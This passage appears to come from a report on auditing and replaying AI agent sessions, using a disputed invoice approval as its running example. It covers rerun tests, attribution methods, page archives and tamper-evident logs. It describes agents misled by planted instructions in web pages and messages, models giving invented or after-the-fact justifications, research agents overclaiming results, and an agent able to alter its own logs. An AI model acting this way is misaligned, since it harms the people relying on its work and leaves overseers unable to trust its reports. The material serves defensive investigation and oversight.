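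The system instructions contain the company's rule about warnings, so without them a reviewer can't tell whether the model received the rule. The model's exact version matters because providers sometimes put a different model behind the same general name.

Even a careful operator may be unable to save everything. The EnvOS researchers stored each prompt, request and image for the Claude insurance runs, but the command-line program they used added its own system prompt and tool definitions, which they couldn't archive. They also have no record of the model's thinking or the sampling settings. Sonnet 5 requested 338 tool calls other than file reads, and the archive doesn't show whether any of them ran or what they returned.

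### Removing content and running the model again

With a complete request, the operator can test whether the note was decisive. The operator changes one piece of content, runs the model several times, and compares its choices with those it makes on the unchanged request. The harness records each reply without carrying it out, so the operator doesn't need access to the portal. The operator does have to leave the current step's reasoning out of the request, because otherwise the model would still read its earlier thoughts about the note after the note was removed.

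The results might look like this (the counts are invented):

| Version of request 037 | Clicks Approve | Asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Supplier's note removed | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Neutral note about delivery times in its place | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Page footer removed instead | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Over 20 runs of each version, removing the note lowers the approval rate from 90% to 30%. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 30 to 77 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A single run of each version would have shown very little, because the model sometimes approves without the note and sometimes asks a person even when the note is present.

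The last two rows are controls for side effects of the editing. Deleting a note leaves a gap or moves other elements, which could also affect the model. The neutral note keeps the layout the same, and removing the footer shows that not every deletion changes the decision. The operator also has to edit the note in both the image and the page text, because either copy could influence the model.

These figures show how the model tends to respond to the request, but they can't show for certain why it approved the request in the recorded run. If the true rates are 90% and 30%, 90 of every 100 runs with the note end in approval, and at most 30 of those would have ended that way without it. The note therefore caused at least two-thirds of the approvals, but nobody can tell whether the recorded approval was one of them.

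Removing one item at a time can also miss content that has a substitute. Suppose the page had also contained a colleague's comment, "Purchase order updated today":

| Supplier's note | Colleague's comment | Clicks Approve |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 18 of 20 |
| Present | Removed | 17 of 20 |
| Removed | Present | 16 of 20 |
| Removed | Removed | 5 of 20 |

Each text seems to have little effect when the other is present, but removing both changes most of the decisions. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the combined effect between them by averaging each text's effect over every order in which they could be added. Adding the note first raises approvals by 60 points (from 25% to 85%) and adding it second raises them by 10 (from 80% to 90%), so its share is 35 points. The comment's share is 30 points, the average of 55 and 5, and the two shares add up to the full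 65-point difference.

### Three systems that rerun agents

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this approach to whole runs. The tool can replace an observation, edit the history, force a different action or switch to another model, and then run the agent forward several times. It can also let the model choose again at one step with nothing changed, which shows how much the outcome depends on that choice. Each result has a confidence interval.

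In Shah's example, a support agent reads a customer message containing a planted instruction and issues a refund it shouldn't have. The refund call is the visible mistake, but the agent had decided on it one step earlier. Rerunning the agent from an early step also redoes all its later choices, so an irrelevant first step can appear to matter. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome, after which the agent is committed.

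Shah tested the tool on artificial runs whose causes were known. In one, the failure required mistakes at two steps. The Shapley estimate assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and almost nothing to a third. The total was 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. These results show that the calculation works on simple cases, but the tests used simulated tools, so they don't show how well it would work on screenshots and live websites.

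Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used reruns to score 13 models on diagnosing failed runs in a simulated back office, where the agent used named tools rather than a screen. Each model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the exact earlier state, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted its success rate from the replacement's.

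This second set of reruns is a placebo. When the researchers restarted the agent at random steps with its own original actions, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, they could wrongly credit these recoveries to a diagnosis. The best model's repairs raised the success rate by 51.3 points after the placebo recoveries were subtracted. The unchanged request in the invoice example serves the same purpose.

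In one failed run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. Replacing the email at step 43 led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Looking up an order at step 34 also helped, with three successes against none. Canale and Soulis point out that a repair can work at a different step from the one where the failure began. If an agent skips a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, a correction at either step can save the run. Likewise, stopping the Approve click would have prevented the mistake but would not have shown whether the note had caused it.

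*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test before an agent acts, to defend against instructions planted in web pages, emails and other outside content. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the system gives the model the same task and past actions, with the outside content rewritten to sound less like a command. If the model no longer proposes the call, the outside content probably caused it, and the system blocks the call.

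On the main benchmark, the defence stopped every attack that used a fixed text, but it used roughly twice the usual number of tokens. Attackers who knew the defence and could keep adjusting their text succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The result of each check is worth saving for an audit, but it comes from a single comparison and doesn't identify which sentence was responsible. For an agent that operates a screen, the harness would also have to alter the words in the screenshot and compare the buttons clicked rather than the coordinates, since two runs may click the same button at slightly different points.

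All of these methods need the model to be available. Shah notes that hosted models can give different replies even at their most predictable setting. Repeated runs can account for this variation, but not for a provider changing or withdrawing the model. An operator can keep a copy of an open-weight model and rerun it years later, but for other models it's best to run the test soon after the incident. Running the agent past its next action also requires the old state of the website, which is often gone.

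### Attribution from the log alone

If reruns are impossible or too expensive, the log can still help investigators decide where to look. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes a question as input along with the log, because one action can have several sources. For the invoice, the answer to "Where did 1020 come from?" is the user's instruction, while the answer to "What justified approval despite the warning?" may be the supplier's note.

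The method uses small open-weight models in place of the original model. It measures how strongly each earlier part of the log affects a model's preference between the recorded action and an alternative that lacks the detail being traced. It also gives weight to parts whose words relate to the question. If three such models disagree about the source, another model chooses among their leading candidates.

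The benchmark contains 1,396 questions about the policy behind an action, the origin of a value, the spread of an error, or the source of unsafe behaviour. The method found the right source for 64.5% of the 1,041 questions reserved for the final test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that read the whole log, scored 60.4%.

The method is wrong about a third of the time, and it analyses text, so the images in a screen recording would first need to be converted to text. Liu and colleagues state that the result traces the visible history and doesn't establish what caused the decision inside the model. The method is probably best used to pick two or three pieces of content from a long log for the operator to test by removing them.

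### Why the model's reasoning is only a lead

Many logs already contain the model's reasoning, which may appear to show what influenced a decision without any of these tests. For example, the model might have written "The supplier confirms that purchasing agreed to the difference, so I can approve" just before clicking.

The sentence is useful evidence because the model wrote it before the action and then had it in context. If the sentence includes information that appeared only in the supplier's note, it also shows that the model received and processed the note. But the model might have approved the invoice without the note, so the sentence doesn't show that the note was decisive.

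An agent's reasoning can also be incomplete or wrong. The Coursera agent supported its recommendation with detailed reasons that it had not found on the site, and Nam and colleagues don't accept an agent's thoughts as evidence of what was on a page. According to He and colleagues, a model influenced by planted text can produce a plausible justification for the harmful action. Asking the model later why it acted gives even weaker evidence, because it has no separate memory of the decision and writes a new explanation from the log.

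A reviewer can treat the stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. If the model cites the note and approvals fall sharply when the note is removed, the test supports the stated reason. If approvals stay at 18 of 20, the model mentioned the note but still usually approves the invoice without it. The reviewer should also test prominent content that the reasoning leaves out. For example, the model might write only "The user asked me to approve this invoice" but approve it just 6 times out of 20 when the note is removed.

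## Replaying a session after the web pages have changed

Suppose the supplier disputes invoice 4471 six months after the run. By then the portal has a new design, and the address of the old approval page returns an error. The company still has its recordings and wants to replay the session, but "replay" can mean four different procedures:

| Procedure | What runs | Question it can answer | Need for the original site |
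|---|---|---|---|
| Playing back images or video | Nothing | What did the screen show? | None |
| Rebuilding the page from page events | A player, without the page's scripts | Which element did the agent click, and what did the fields contain? | None for the structure, though the player may try to download images |
| Loading the page from archived network responses | The page's scripts, in a real browser | What else did the page contain, and what would its buttons send? | None if the archive is complete |
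| Repeating the actions on the live site | The page, the server and every connected service | Do the same actions work today? | Essential |

A reviewer can use archived responses to check details that are missing from the screenshots. The reviewer could scroll down to the preselected box for automatic approval and inspect the script behind the Approve button. Repeating the actions on the live portal shows how the portal behaves now, which is weak evidence of how it behaved six months ago.

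A product's "replay" button may do any of these things, or it may also run the agent again. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recording system with four modes. Its forensic mode only shows the stored record and executes nothing, so it suits an investigator's first look. The other three modes run the agent's program again, one with the same model, one with a possibly different model, and one with the model's stored replies.

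### Loading a page from archived responses

The archive can be a HAR file, the export format for network logs, or a WARC (Web ARChive) file, which stores largely the same information but keeps repeated content only once. A replay from either format works like this:

1. The replay tool starts a browser and directs its traffic to the archive.
2. The browser requests the page, and the tool looks for a matching request in the archive.
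3. The tool returns the stored response.
4. The browser runs the page's scripts, which request more files and data, and the tool looks up each of these too.
5. If the archive has no match, the tool returns an error or a substitute.

Rebuilding a page from a HAR file requires the contents of the responses, which some HAR files lack. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) collected 108 HAR files with headers only, to save space and avoid capturing users' content. The headers were enough to study network traffic, but not to rebuild a page.

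Matching is difficult because a page rarely sends exactly the same request twice. The address may contain the time or a session number:

```
recorded   GET /invoices/4471?session=a81f&t=1765461787
replay     GET /invoices/4471?session=c20e&t=1781013600
compared   GET /invoices/4471
```

In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) automated the search for these changing values so that they could build training sites for web agents. Their system records a visit, replays it, and compares each unmatched request with similar ones in the recording. It then writes site-specific rules that remove the changing values from addresses, headers and submitted data. If a request still has no exact match, the system tries progressively looser ones. It also invents responses for requests that the task doesn't need, such as those to analytics services. Finally, it replays the site with the network cut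 off. Kar and colleagues kept 15,600 archived environments in which an agent could still complete its task.

An investigator needs stricter matching rules than a training system. If the portal used addresses such as `/view?id=4471` and a rule removed the `id`, the replay could show a different invoice without reporting an error. The replay log should therefore label each response as exactly matched, loosely matched, invented or missing.

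Missing responses usually come from parts of the site the agent never visited. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) has agents work on archived copies of real websites, and its server displays an error if a required file isn't in the archive. The paper also reports that sites which block robots often can't be archived at all. Some tools, including Playwright, can instead pass unmatched requests to the live network. An investigator should turn this off, because it mixes today's content with the recording and could send a real request to the portal.

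An archive also has no working server behind it. The browser loaded the invoice page before and after the approval, so the archive contains two responses for the same address. The tool has to use the order of the requests to choose between them. If it always returned the first, the invoice would still appear to be awaiting approval after the click, and if it always returned the second, the invoice would look approved from the start.

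### Why a replayed page differs from the original

Even with every response in the archive, the page's scripts may behave differently when they run again. Repeating actions on a live site adds further differences:

| Cause | Possible effect on the invoice page | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A script compares the due date with today's date and marks the invoice overdue | Setting the browser's clock to the time of the session |
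| Random values | A script creates a new request number that matches nothing in the archive | Fixing the random values, or ignoring that number when matching |
| Login state | The old session has expired, so the live portal shows a login page | Archived responses, or a test account |
| Personalised content | The reviewer's account has more rights and displays an extra button | An account with the same role and settings |
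| Browser version | A newer browser refuses to load one of the page's scripts | Keeping the browser version used in the session |
| Server-side state | The invoice is already approved, so there is no Approve button | A test system with the earlier data |

The browser version matters more as a recording ages. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of secure pages that load scripts over an insecure connection. Chromium allowed this before 2015 and later blocked it, so an archived page from 2010 can lose some of its functions in a current browser. The operating system, the language setting and whether the browser has a visible window can also change the result of a replay.

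Timing is harder to control. *RepliCore* (2026) notes that when a browser runs waiting code can depend on the browser and on how busy it is. Archived files also load without the usual network delay, so some scripts start earlier than they did in the recorded session.

### Recording what the page did

Hantke and colleagues recorded the page's behaviour directly, so that researchers can study it without running the page again. Their tool, WebREC, is a modified version of Chromium that saves three files for each page: a screenshot taken at the end, a HAR file and a graph of the page's behaviour. The graph shows which script sent a request, changed the DOM or called a browser function, along with the function's arguments and result. In the invoice example, the graph could show which script added the box for automatic approval.

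To measure accuracy, they visited 10,000 popular websites and made a bundle, a HAR file and a WARC file from the same visit. They also counted calls to two groups of browser functions during the visit. Next they replayed the HAR and WARC files and counted the calls again. On the 8,150 sites where everything worked, this gave 42,179 counts to compare, one for each function used on each site:

| Compared with the live visit | Bundle | HAR replay | WARC replay |
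|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of calls | 93% | 54% | 54% |
| More calls | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| Fewer calls | Under 1% | 42% | 42% |

Most of the bundle's extra calls were real calls that the counting scripts had missed. The replays often made too few calls because no live server was there to respond. For example, an archived advertisement showed only a static logo, while the live page had loaded the full advertisement.

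These figures can overstate how much of a replayed page is wrong, because a missing advert can remove many calls without affecting the form next to it. The comparison also favours the bundle, since its counts come from a stored record while the other two come from running the page again. On the other hand, the test used the same browser for recording and replay and only loaded each site's address. An invoice page behind a login and several clicks could well diverge more, particularly after a few browser updates.

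Stored behaviour also lets someone correct an analysis later. Hantke and colleagues tested code from an earlier study of scripts embedded in web pages and found errors in it. Fixing them reduced the number of affected sites in the new data from 6,188 to 1,644. They couldn't correct the earlier study's figures because no suitable dataset was published with it.

The extra storage is modest. Bundles averaged 10.2 MB per site, of which the graph took up 1.5 MB and the screenshot 0.4 MB. HAR files made by a separate recorder were larger, averaging 13.6 MB, because they included the browser's own background traffic. The bigger burden for operators is running agents in a modified browser and keeping it up to date. The developers say each Chromium release takes them less than an hour to update for. The graph leaves out service workers, and the single screenshot can't replace frames captured before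 and after each action.

### Finding the same element on a fresh page

An investigator who repeats recorded actions has to find each target again. Coordinates fail as soon as the layout changes, and element numbers can fail even when the page looks the same. Suppose the portal has added an announcement since the session:

```
recorded session               fresh session
a338  text box "Amount"        a338  announcement
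a339  button "Approve"         a339  text box "Amount"
a340  button "Reject"          a340  button "Approve"
```

A recorded click on `a339` now lands in the amount field, and a click on `a340` approves an invoice that the agent had rejected.

In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) had this problem with WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the ServiceNow business platform. They wanted to return to a chosen step of a successful run, remove part of the page and see whether the agent could still finish the task. But the page differed slightly in each new browser session because it contained timestamps and elements that depended on loading times.

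The researchers solved this by normalising both versions of the page, which means removing or replacing whatever normally differs between sessions. The program applies 90 rules and also tidies blank space. Some rules delete announcement banners, loading symbols and tooltips. Others replace dates, session tokens, user names and record numbers with fixed labels. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proposed rules after comparing pages, and the researchers checked each one. After normalising the pages, the program renumbers the remaining elements in order and matches those with the same number.

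The method produced 59 usable test cases from 321 sampled steps, but this isn't a replay success rate, because the researchers also discarded steps when the agent didn't need the removed content. They don't separately report how often the replay reached the right state. The rules apply only to ServiceNow.

Some of these rules would be dangerous in an investigation. One replaces record numbers, which makes the pages for invoices 4471 and 4472 look alike. Another deletes list rows, which may include the relevant invoice. An investigator can use the normalised page to find a likely match, but should then compare the element's role, name and surrounding text with the original recording.

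### How often archived runs can be reproduced

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* measured reproduction under much easier conditions. Its agents wrote code for AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications, so they didn't have to draw screens or find buttons. The researchers reran the archived code from 71 failed runs, unchanged, on fresh copies of the applications. They repeated each run twice with the original settings and twice more while also resetting the random number generator before each step.

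| What had to match in both repetitions | Original settings | Random generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Login tokens caused most of the mismatches. With the original settings, 25 of the 29 began with text about when a token would expire. When the researchers let the code continue, 24 of those 25 runs still made the right database changes and produced the right test result, and the other ran out of time. All 41 runs with at most one login matched under both settings. Of the 30 runs with two or more logins, only one matched with the original settings, compared with 27 when the generator was reset.

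In the other four mismatches, the text and test result were the same but the databases differed, including in the codes that users receive to reset a password. Checking only the text and test result would have missed these mismatches.

Two replays can also pass all three checks and still behave differently afterwards. In one case, the original settings produced 20 different login tokens, while resetting the generator produced the same token every time. The researchers then ran a program that logged out and tried to change a playlist using the first token. This worked when there were 20 tokens, because the first was still valid. When there was only one token, logging out had cancelled it, and the application refused the request.

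Applying these results to agents that operate screens is an inference, but websites also use login tokens and random codes, so the same problems will probably occur. A replay on a live site is likely to succeed less often than in the experiments, where the researchers could hold the simulated time fixed and restore every database, and no colleague was changing the data.

### Actions that pay, send or delete

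Repeating the recorded clicks on the live portal could pay the supplier another 1,020 or send a second email. If the page has changed, a click could also approve a different invoice. An investigator can't reliably undo these effects.

NovaFabric reduces the risk by grading each tool according to what a repeated call would do. From lowest to highest, the grades are: no effect, read-only, changes that are harmless to repeat, changes that are not, effects on outside systems, and unknown effects. For example, setting an amount to 1,020 twice is harmless, but creating a payment twice is not. The system replaces any tool above the permitted grade with a stub that doesn't carry out the action. Grading is harder for an agent that operates a screen, because a click can open a menu or transfer money. The harness would have to grade each click by its target and block it if the target is unknown.

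Seyedkazemi Ardebili replayed ten recorded runs in the NovaFabric mode that uses stored model replies. None of the replays contacted the model, but the system still sent the agent's tool calls to real machines. Two replays finished within five minutes, and the other eight got stuck on network connections and similar steps. The replay report also wrongly counted the tool calls as answered from storage, an error the project has since fixed. Cutting off the network is safer than relying on a replay mode's reassuring name or its report.

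Archived responses avoid these effects as long as the browser can't reach the live site. But if the agent itself runs again, it may make a request that has no archived response. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of responses is then not enough, and that the experiment needs a rule for unmatched requests. The operator also has to reset any simulated data between attempts, or the second attempt will start with an invoice that is already approved.

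For actions that change data, a working copy is better. The portal's supplier may offer a test system, which the company can fill with the old invoice and settings. The company can also rebuild part of the site. *WebHarbor* (2026) uses coding agents to reconstruct websites that have their own databases and can be reliably reset, and people check the results. It began with the 15 sites and 643 tasks of an older benchmark, WebVoyager, whose live websites had changed. Such a copy contains only the pages and functions that the chosen tasks need. It can help test how an agent behaves, but it isn't evidence of what the original page contained.

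### When the original page no longer exists

For invoice 4471, an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. **Start with playback.** Use the images and text that the model received, then the frames from before and after the click. None of this runs anything.
2. **Rebuild the page from its page events with the network off.** This prevents the player from downloading newer images. Compare the result with a screenshot from the same moment.
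3. **Load the archived responses, also with the network off.** Use the old browser version, language and window size, and set the clock to the time of the session. The list of saved versions in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) is a useful model for future runs. It includes the model, the prompt template, the program that interprets actions and an image of the environment.
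4. **Check the replay against the recording.** List missing and loosely matched responses. If the replayed page shows 1,200 and the screenshot shows 1,020, rely on the screenshot for what was visible and find out why the replay differs.
5. **Look for other copies.** Ask the portal's owner for the invoice history and an old version of the page. Public archives rarely contain pages behind a login. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that the Wayback Machine, the best-known public archive, holds only a limited set of saved states and returns errors for the rest.
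6. **Repeat actions only on a test system.** Use invented payment details and an email server that can't send messages outside the company.
7. **State the source of each finding.** "The screenshot shows 1,020" is an observation from the session. "The rebuilt page sends an approval request when someone clicks the button" describes a later test. If the automatic approval box appears only in a loosely matched response, the report should leave open whether the agent's page contained it.

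## Protecting the record from tampering: recorded administrator sessions as a model

The investigation of invoice 4471 relies on recordings that only the company has held for six months, so the supplier can reasonably ask whether anyone edited them. Companies had a similar problem with human administrators long before they had agents, because a person who can change any file on a server can usually change its logs too. Many adopted privileged session recording, in which administrators reach important machines only through a gateway that records what they do.

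### How a gateway records an administrator

Products differ in the details, but a typical session runs like this:

1. The administrator signs in to the gateway under their own name and asks for a particular server.
2. The gateway takes the server's password or key from a protected store and logs in. The administrator never sees the password.
3. The administrator's keystrokes and the server's screen pass through the gateway, which records both.
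4. The gateway indexes the commands typed and the titles of the windows opened. A reviewer can search for "payroll" and jump to that moment.
5. A supervisor can watch the session live and cut it off.
6. The gateway stores the recording where the administrator can't reach it. Only certain people may play it, and the gateway logs each playback.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes session recording as control AU-14 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The control requires an organisation to decide who may record, view, hear or log a user's session, and under what circumstances. It also requires the organisation to consult lawyers, since recording people at work raises privacy questions. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, reproduces the text in *Audit and Accountability (AU)* but doesn't include AU-14 in any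 of its standard sets of requirements.

In its discussion of AU-14, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, NIST expects organisations to turn recording on in well-defined situations, such as when they suspect a particular person. This works poorly for agents because an operator seldom knows in advance which run will go wrong. An optional addition to the control suits agents better because it starts session audits automatically when the system starts.

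Some products place the recorder on the machine that hosts the session. Citrix's *Scalability considerations* describes a recorder for virtual desktops that sends its data to a central server. It saves the data stream that draws the remote screen, but not the channels for printing or for the user's own drives. If someone copied a customer list to a laptop through the drive channel, the recording would contain only what appeared on the screen.

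If the central server falls behind, the data may wait in a queue on the session's machine. By default, the server discards any piece that takes more than two hours to arrive, and the recording then plays only up to the first missing piece. Citrix gives priority to the user's work, so it never stops a session because of a backlog.

Agent operators should usually make the opposite choice. Another NIST control shuts a system down, or limits what it can do, when logging fails. A harness can similarly pause the agent between actions until the recorder works again, which rarely does more than delay the task. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that holds the queue could also delete data before it is sent.

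### What carries over to agents

| Feature | Use for an administrator | Use for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Named login | Shows which person connected | Shows which agent and run connected, and who started it |
| Password supplied by the gateway | The person never learns it | It never enters the model's input or the log of typed text |
| Recorder out of reach | The person can't edit the recording | The recorder runs on another machine, under an account the agent can't use |
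| Searchable index | Finds commands and window titles | Finds resolved actions, such as every click on "Approve" |
| Live viewing and termination | A supervisor stops a suspicious session | The harness holds risky actions until a person confirms them |
| Restricted playback | Only chosen reviewers watch | The same, and other agents can't read the recordings either |

If the company in the invoice case gave the agent its own account instead of the employee login `m.khan`, the portal's history would identify the agent directly, removing one of the ambiguities. NIST's control on non-repudiation (evidence that prevents someone from plausibly denying an action) already covers a process acting on a person's behalf, and FedRAMP applies it to approvals.

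Some portals don't allow a separate account. The gateway's log could still show that an agent's run used Khan's login from 14:01 to 14:05. But if Khan was also working in the portal at that time, the company would have to match the recorded clicks to the portal's entries.

### What doesn't carry over

Like any screen video, a gateway's recording doesn't show what the model received. The harness sends the model's input to the model provider over another connection, so the operator needs a second recorder for that traffic. This recorder must also be outside the agent's control and use the same clock as the gateway.

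A gateway built for remote desktops may miss even the agent's clicks. A harness that controls Chrome through its debugging protocol sends commands straight to the browser, without a remote keyboard or mouse, so the gateway won't record them unless the operator routes them through it.

Agents also produce far more sessions than people can watch. A company that ran 200 agents for eight hours a day would record 1,600 hours of sessions daily. A reviewer watching at four times normal speed for eight hours would cover 32 of those hours, so the company would need 50 reviewers. In practice, it has to use automatic checks to choose sessions and have people watch a small share. Stopping a session live is also of limited use, because an agent can correct an invoice and approve it in one batch of actions before a supervisor reacts. According to Citrix, live playback also lags when the recording server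 is behind.

An agent on an employee's laptop may bypass the gateway by opening the portal in the local browser, where the employee may already be logged in. The company can prevent this by having the portal accept connections only from the gateway, or by storing the password only on the gateway. Neither measure records what the agent does with local files or on other websites.

### Recordings in a folder on the agent's machine

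By contrast, BrowserOS neo, a browser for AI agents, leaves its records under the user's control, according to its documentation. It stores its audit history, screenshots and replay data in one folder in the user's home directory, `~/.browserclaw/`. The program that manages them accepts requests only from the same computer and sends nothing to the company. The user can remove a session by deleting its files.

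This is good for privacy and adequate for debugging. The recorder runs only in tabs that the agent opened, so it doesn't capture the user's own browsing. The folder is weak evidence in a dispute, because anyone who can use the account can change or delete the files without leaving an obvious trace. That includes the agent if it can run commands or open files under the account. BrowserOS doesn't describe any protection against such changes. A nightly copy to another company's storage would help, but the files could still be edited before each copy.

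Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, tried to keep the record on the user's computer but outside the agent's control. Their system is a research assistant that reads files and runs analyses but doesn't operate a screen. They wanted a record that didn't rely on the agent's own account because overclaiming was the most common failure in their earlier benchmark of nine models, appearing in 31.4% of assessments.

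The system keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. When it corrects an entry, the old one stays visible, struck through. Separately, the application logs each of the agent's tool calls, recording the inputs, the time, the model in use and the files touched. Each file gets a fingerprint, so the application can warn that a figure has changed since the agent cited it in the notebook.

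The log marks a link between an action and a file as *observed*, *inferred* or *declared*. A declared link is based only on the model's statement, and the application never upgrades it. The same labels would suit the invoice log, where the model might write "the agent checked the purchase order" whether or not the check happened.

Brueckner and colleagues are frank about what their log misses:

- When the agent runs a command, the application compares the working folder before and after. It doesn't know what the command did in between.
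- It looks for changes in a file's size or modification time, so it misses a rewrite that preserves both.
- A very quick command can finish before the first survey of the folder does, and its changes then go unrecorded.
- If the agent delegates work to a helper, the application collects the helper's record afterwards. A matching fingerprint proves only that the file hasn't changed since then.
- The log leaves out jobs on rented remote machines, along with software versions and random seeds, which someone would need to repeat an analysis.

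The developers identified these limits from their knowledge of their own program. When they compared it with two other platforms, they scored the files the agents delivered, so nobody has yet measured how complete the log is.

The separation is also weaker than it sounds, because the agent can run commands with all of the researcher's permissions. It has no tool for writing to the log, but the log is a text file in the project folder, so a command could presumably edit it. The paper's title describes the notebook as "hash-chained", but the paper's description of the two records covers fingerprints of files and doesn't mention a chain between entries. A screen-operating agent's recorder should run under at least a different account, and preferably on a different machine.

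### Hash chaining

A file's hash, or fingerprint, changes completely if anyone alters a single character. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. Bernstein's *Browser / computer-use adapter (computer_use)*, part of the documentation for a program that runs coding agents, applies this to screen actions. Slightly simplified, its formula is:

```
entry hash = SHA-256(previous hash, hash of the screen before the action, action)
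```

For the invoice, the chain might look like this (the hashes are invented and shortened to four characters):

| Entry | Action | Screen before | Previous hash | Entry hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click text box "Amount" | `5e1c` | none | `9b27` |
| 2 | Type 1020 | `d40a` | `9b27` | `41fd` |
| 3 | Click button "Approve" | `83b6` | `41fd` | `c803` |

Suppose someone later changes 1020 to 1200 in the second entry. Recalculating that entry's hash gives `77ae`, which doesn't match the stored `41fd`. The forger can store `77ae` instead, but then the third entry refers to a hash that no longer exists. Changing a screenshot has the same effect. In Bernstein's system, the check fails if even one byte of a screenshot changes, and it identifies the exact action.

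A forger can recalculate the third entry as well. Its hash becomes, say, `e95b`, and the chain is consistent again, so only someone who kept the original hash, `c803`, can detect the change. Deleting the third entry likewise leaves a valid chain of two. The company therefore has to give the final hash to someone it doesn't control, such as the supplier, soon after the run. Bernstein also signs every entry with a secret key, which stops outsiders from forging one, but the supplier is worried about forgery by the company, which holds the key.

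Bernstein's formula covers the screen before each action. The chain for the invoice would protect the image of the Approve button but not the page that appeared after the click, so an operator should add a closing entry with the final frame. Bernstein also stores a hash of any typed text in place of the text. A reviewer can check whether "1020" was typed by hashing it and comparing the results, but anyone else with the hash could recover a short number by trying every possibility.

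### Trusted timestamps and write-once storage

A trusted timestamp provides outside evidence of when the record existed. The company sends only the final hash, not the screenshots, to a timestamping service, which adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns them. If the service stamps `c803` at 14:05 on the day of the run, the company can later show that this exact chain existed by then. A version forged six months afterwards would need a different stamp with a later date.

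The stamp shows only the latest time the record could have been written. If the company waits until the end of the month to request it, someone has had weeks to rewrite the chain. The stamp also doesn't confirm that the click happened at 14:03:13, because that time comes from the recorder's own clock. An operator can limit both problems by requesting stamps every few minutes during a run.

Write-once storage accepts a file and then refuses to change or delete it, either permanently or until a set date. NIST's catalogue includes hardware that enforces this, and cloud providers offer similar locks. It also lists milder measures, such as storing logs on a physically separate system and requiring two people to approve a deletion. Locked storage prevents the loss of a recording, whereas a hash chain can only reveal that something has changed. (The lock becomes a problem if the recording contains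 personal data that the company must erase.)

| Protection | What it can prove | How a false record can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Nobody changed an entry after an outsider received the final hash | The operator rewrites the chain before sharing that hash |
| Trusted timestamp | The chain existed by a certain time | The operator falsifies the chain before the stamp |
| Write-once storage | The stored file is the one the operator submitted | The operator submits a false or incomplete file |

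None of these protections shows that the recorder captured everything or captured it correctly. If the harness logs a click on Reject as a click on Approve, the chain preserves the mistake, and if the harness never logs the click, the chain has no gap to reveal the omission. To find such errors, a reviewer has to compare the log with records the harness didn't write, such as the gateway's video, the model provider's traffic or the portal's change history.

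### How a US court admits a recording

Before a US federal court considers a recording, the side offering it must authenticate it by showing that it is what that side claims. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for this. The company needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video shows the agent's session.

The usual way to authenticate a recording is through testimony from a witness with knowledge. An engineer could explain where the recorder ran, how it captured frames, who had access to the files and how the company retrieved the file in question. Rule 901(b)(9) also allows evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found 19 federal opinions that discussed authentication under this rule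 between January 2020 and April 2026. Four involved images of information on a device, including screenshots. The courts considered the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in 12 of the 19, and 13 of the opinions also mentioned a knowledgeable witness.

Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person can replace live testimony, provided the other side receives notice. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system produces. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives the contents of a website and the entry records of a security system as examples. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, for example from a phone or hard drive. The expert normally certifies that the copy's hash matches the original's.

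The invoice recording would probably need both certificates. One would explain how the recorder made the video, and the other would confirm that the court's copy is identical to the stored file. According to LexBlog, a 902(13) certificate for a computer's record of connected USB devices must describe how the system records them, why the result is accurate and how the printout reflects the stored data. A certificate for a page-event recording would likewise have to explain how the player rebuilds the page, so a video of the display is easier to authenticate.

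Courts can reject vague certificates. In one case described in the *Texas Law Review* essay, a New York court refused to approve spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their origin or reliability. A Mississippi court ruled that data on a delivery truck's movements wasn't self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy.

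Because the standard is low, a court could well admit recordings from a folder like BrowserOS's on the user's testimony alone. The supplier could then argue that the jury should give them little weight, and an outside recorder and an early timestamp help the company most against that argument. Admitting a recording also doesn't establish that everything on the screen is true. For instance, the supplier's note about purchasing is a person's statement, so hearsay rules may limit its use.

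### The proposed rules on AI evidence

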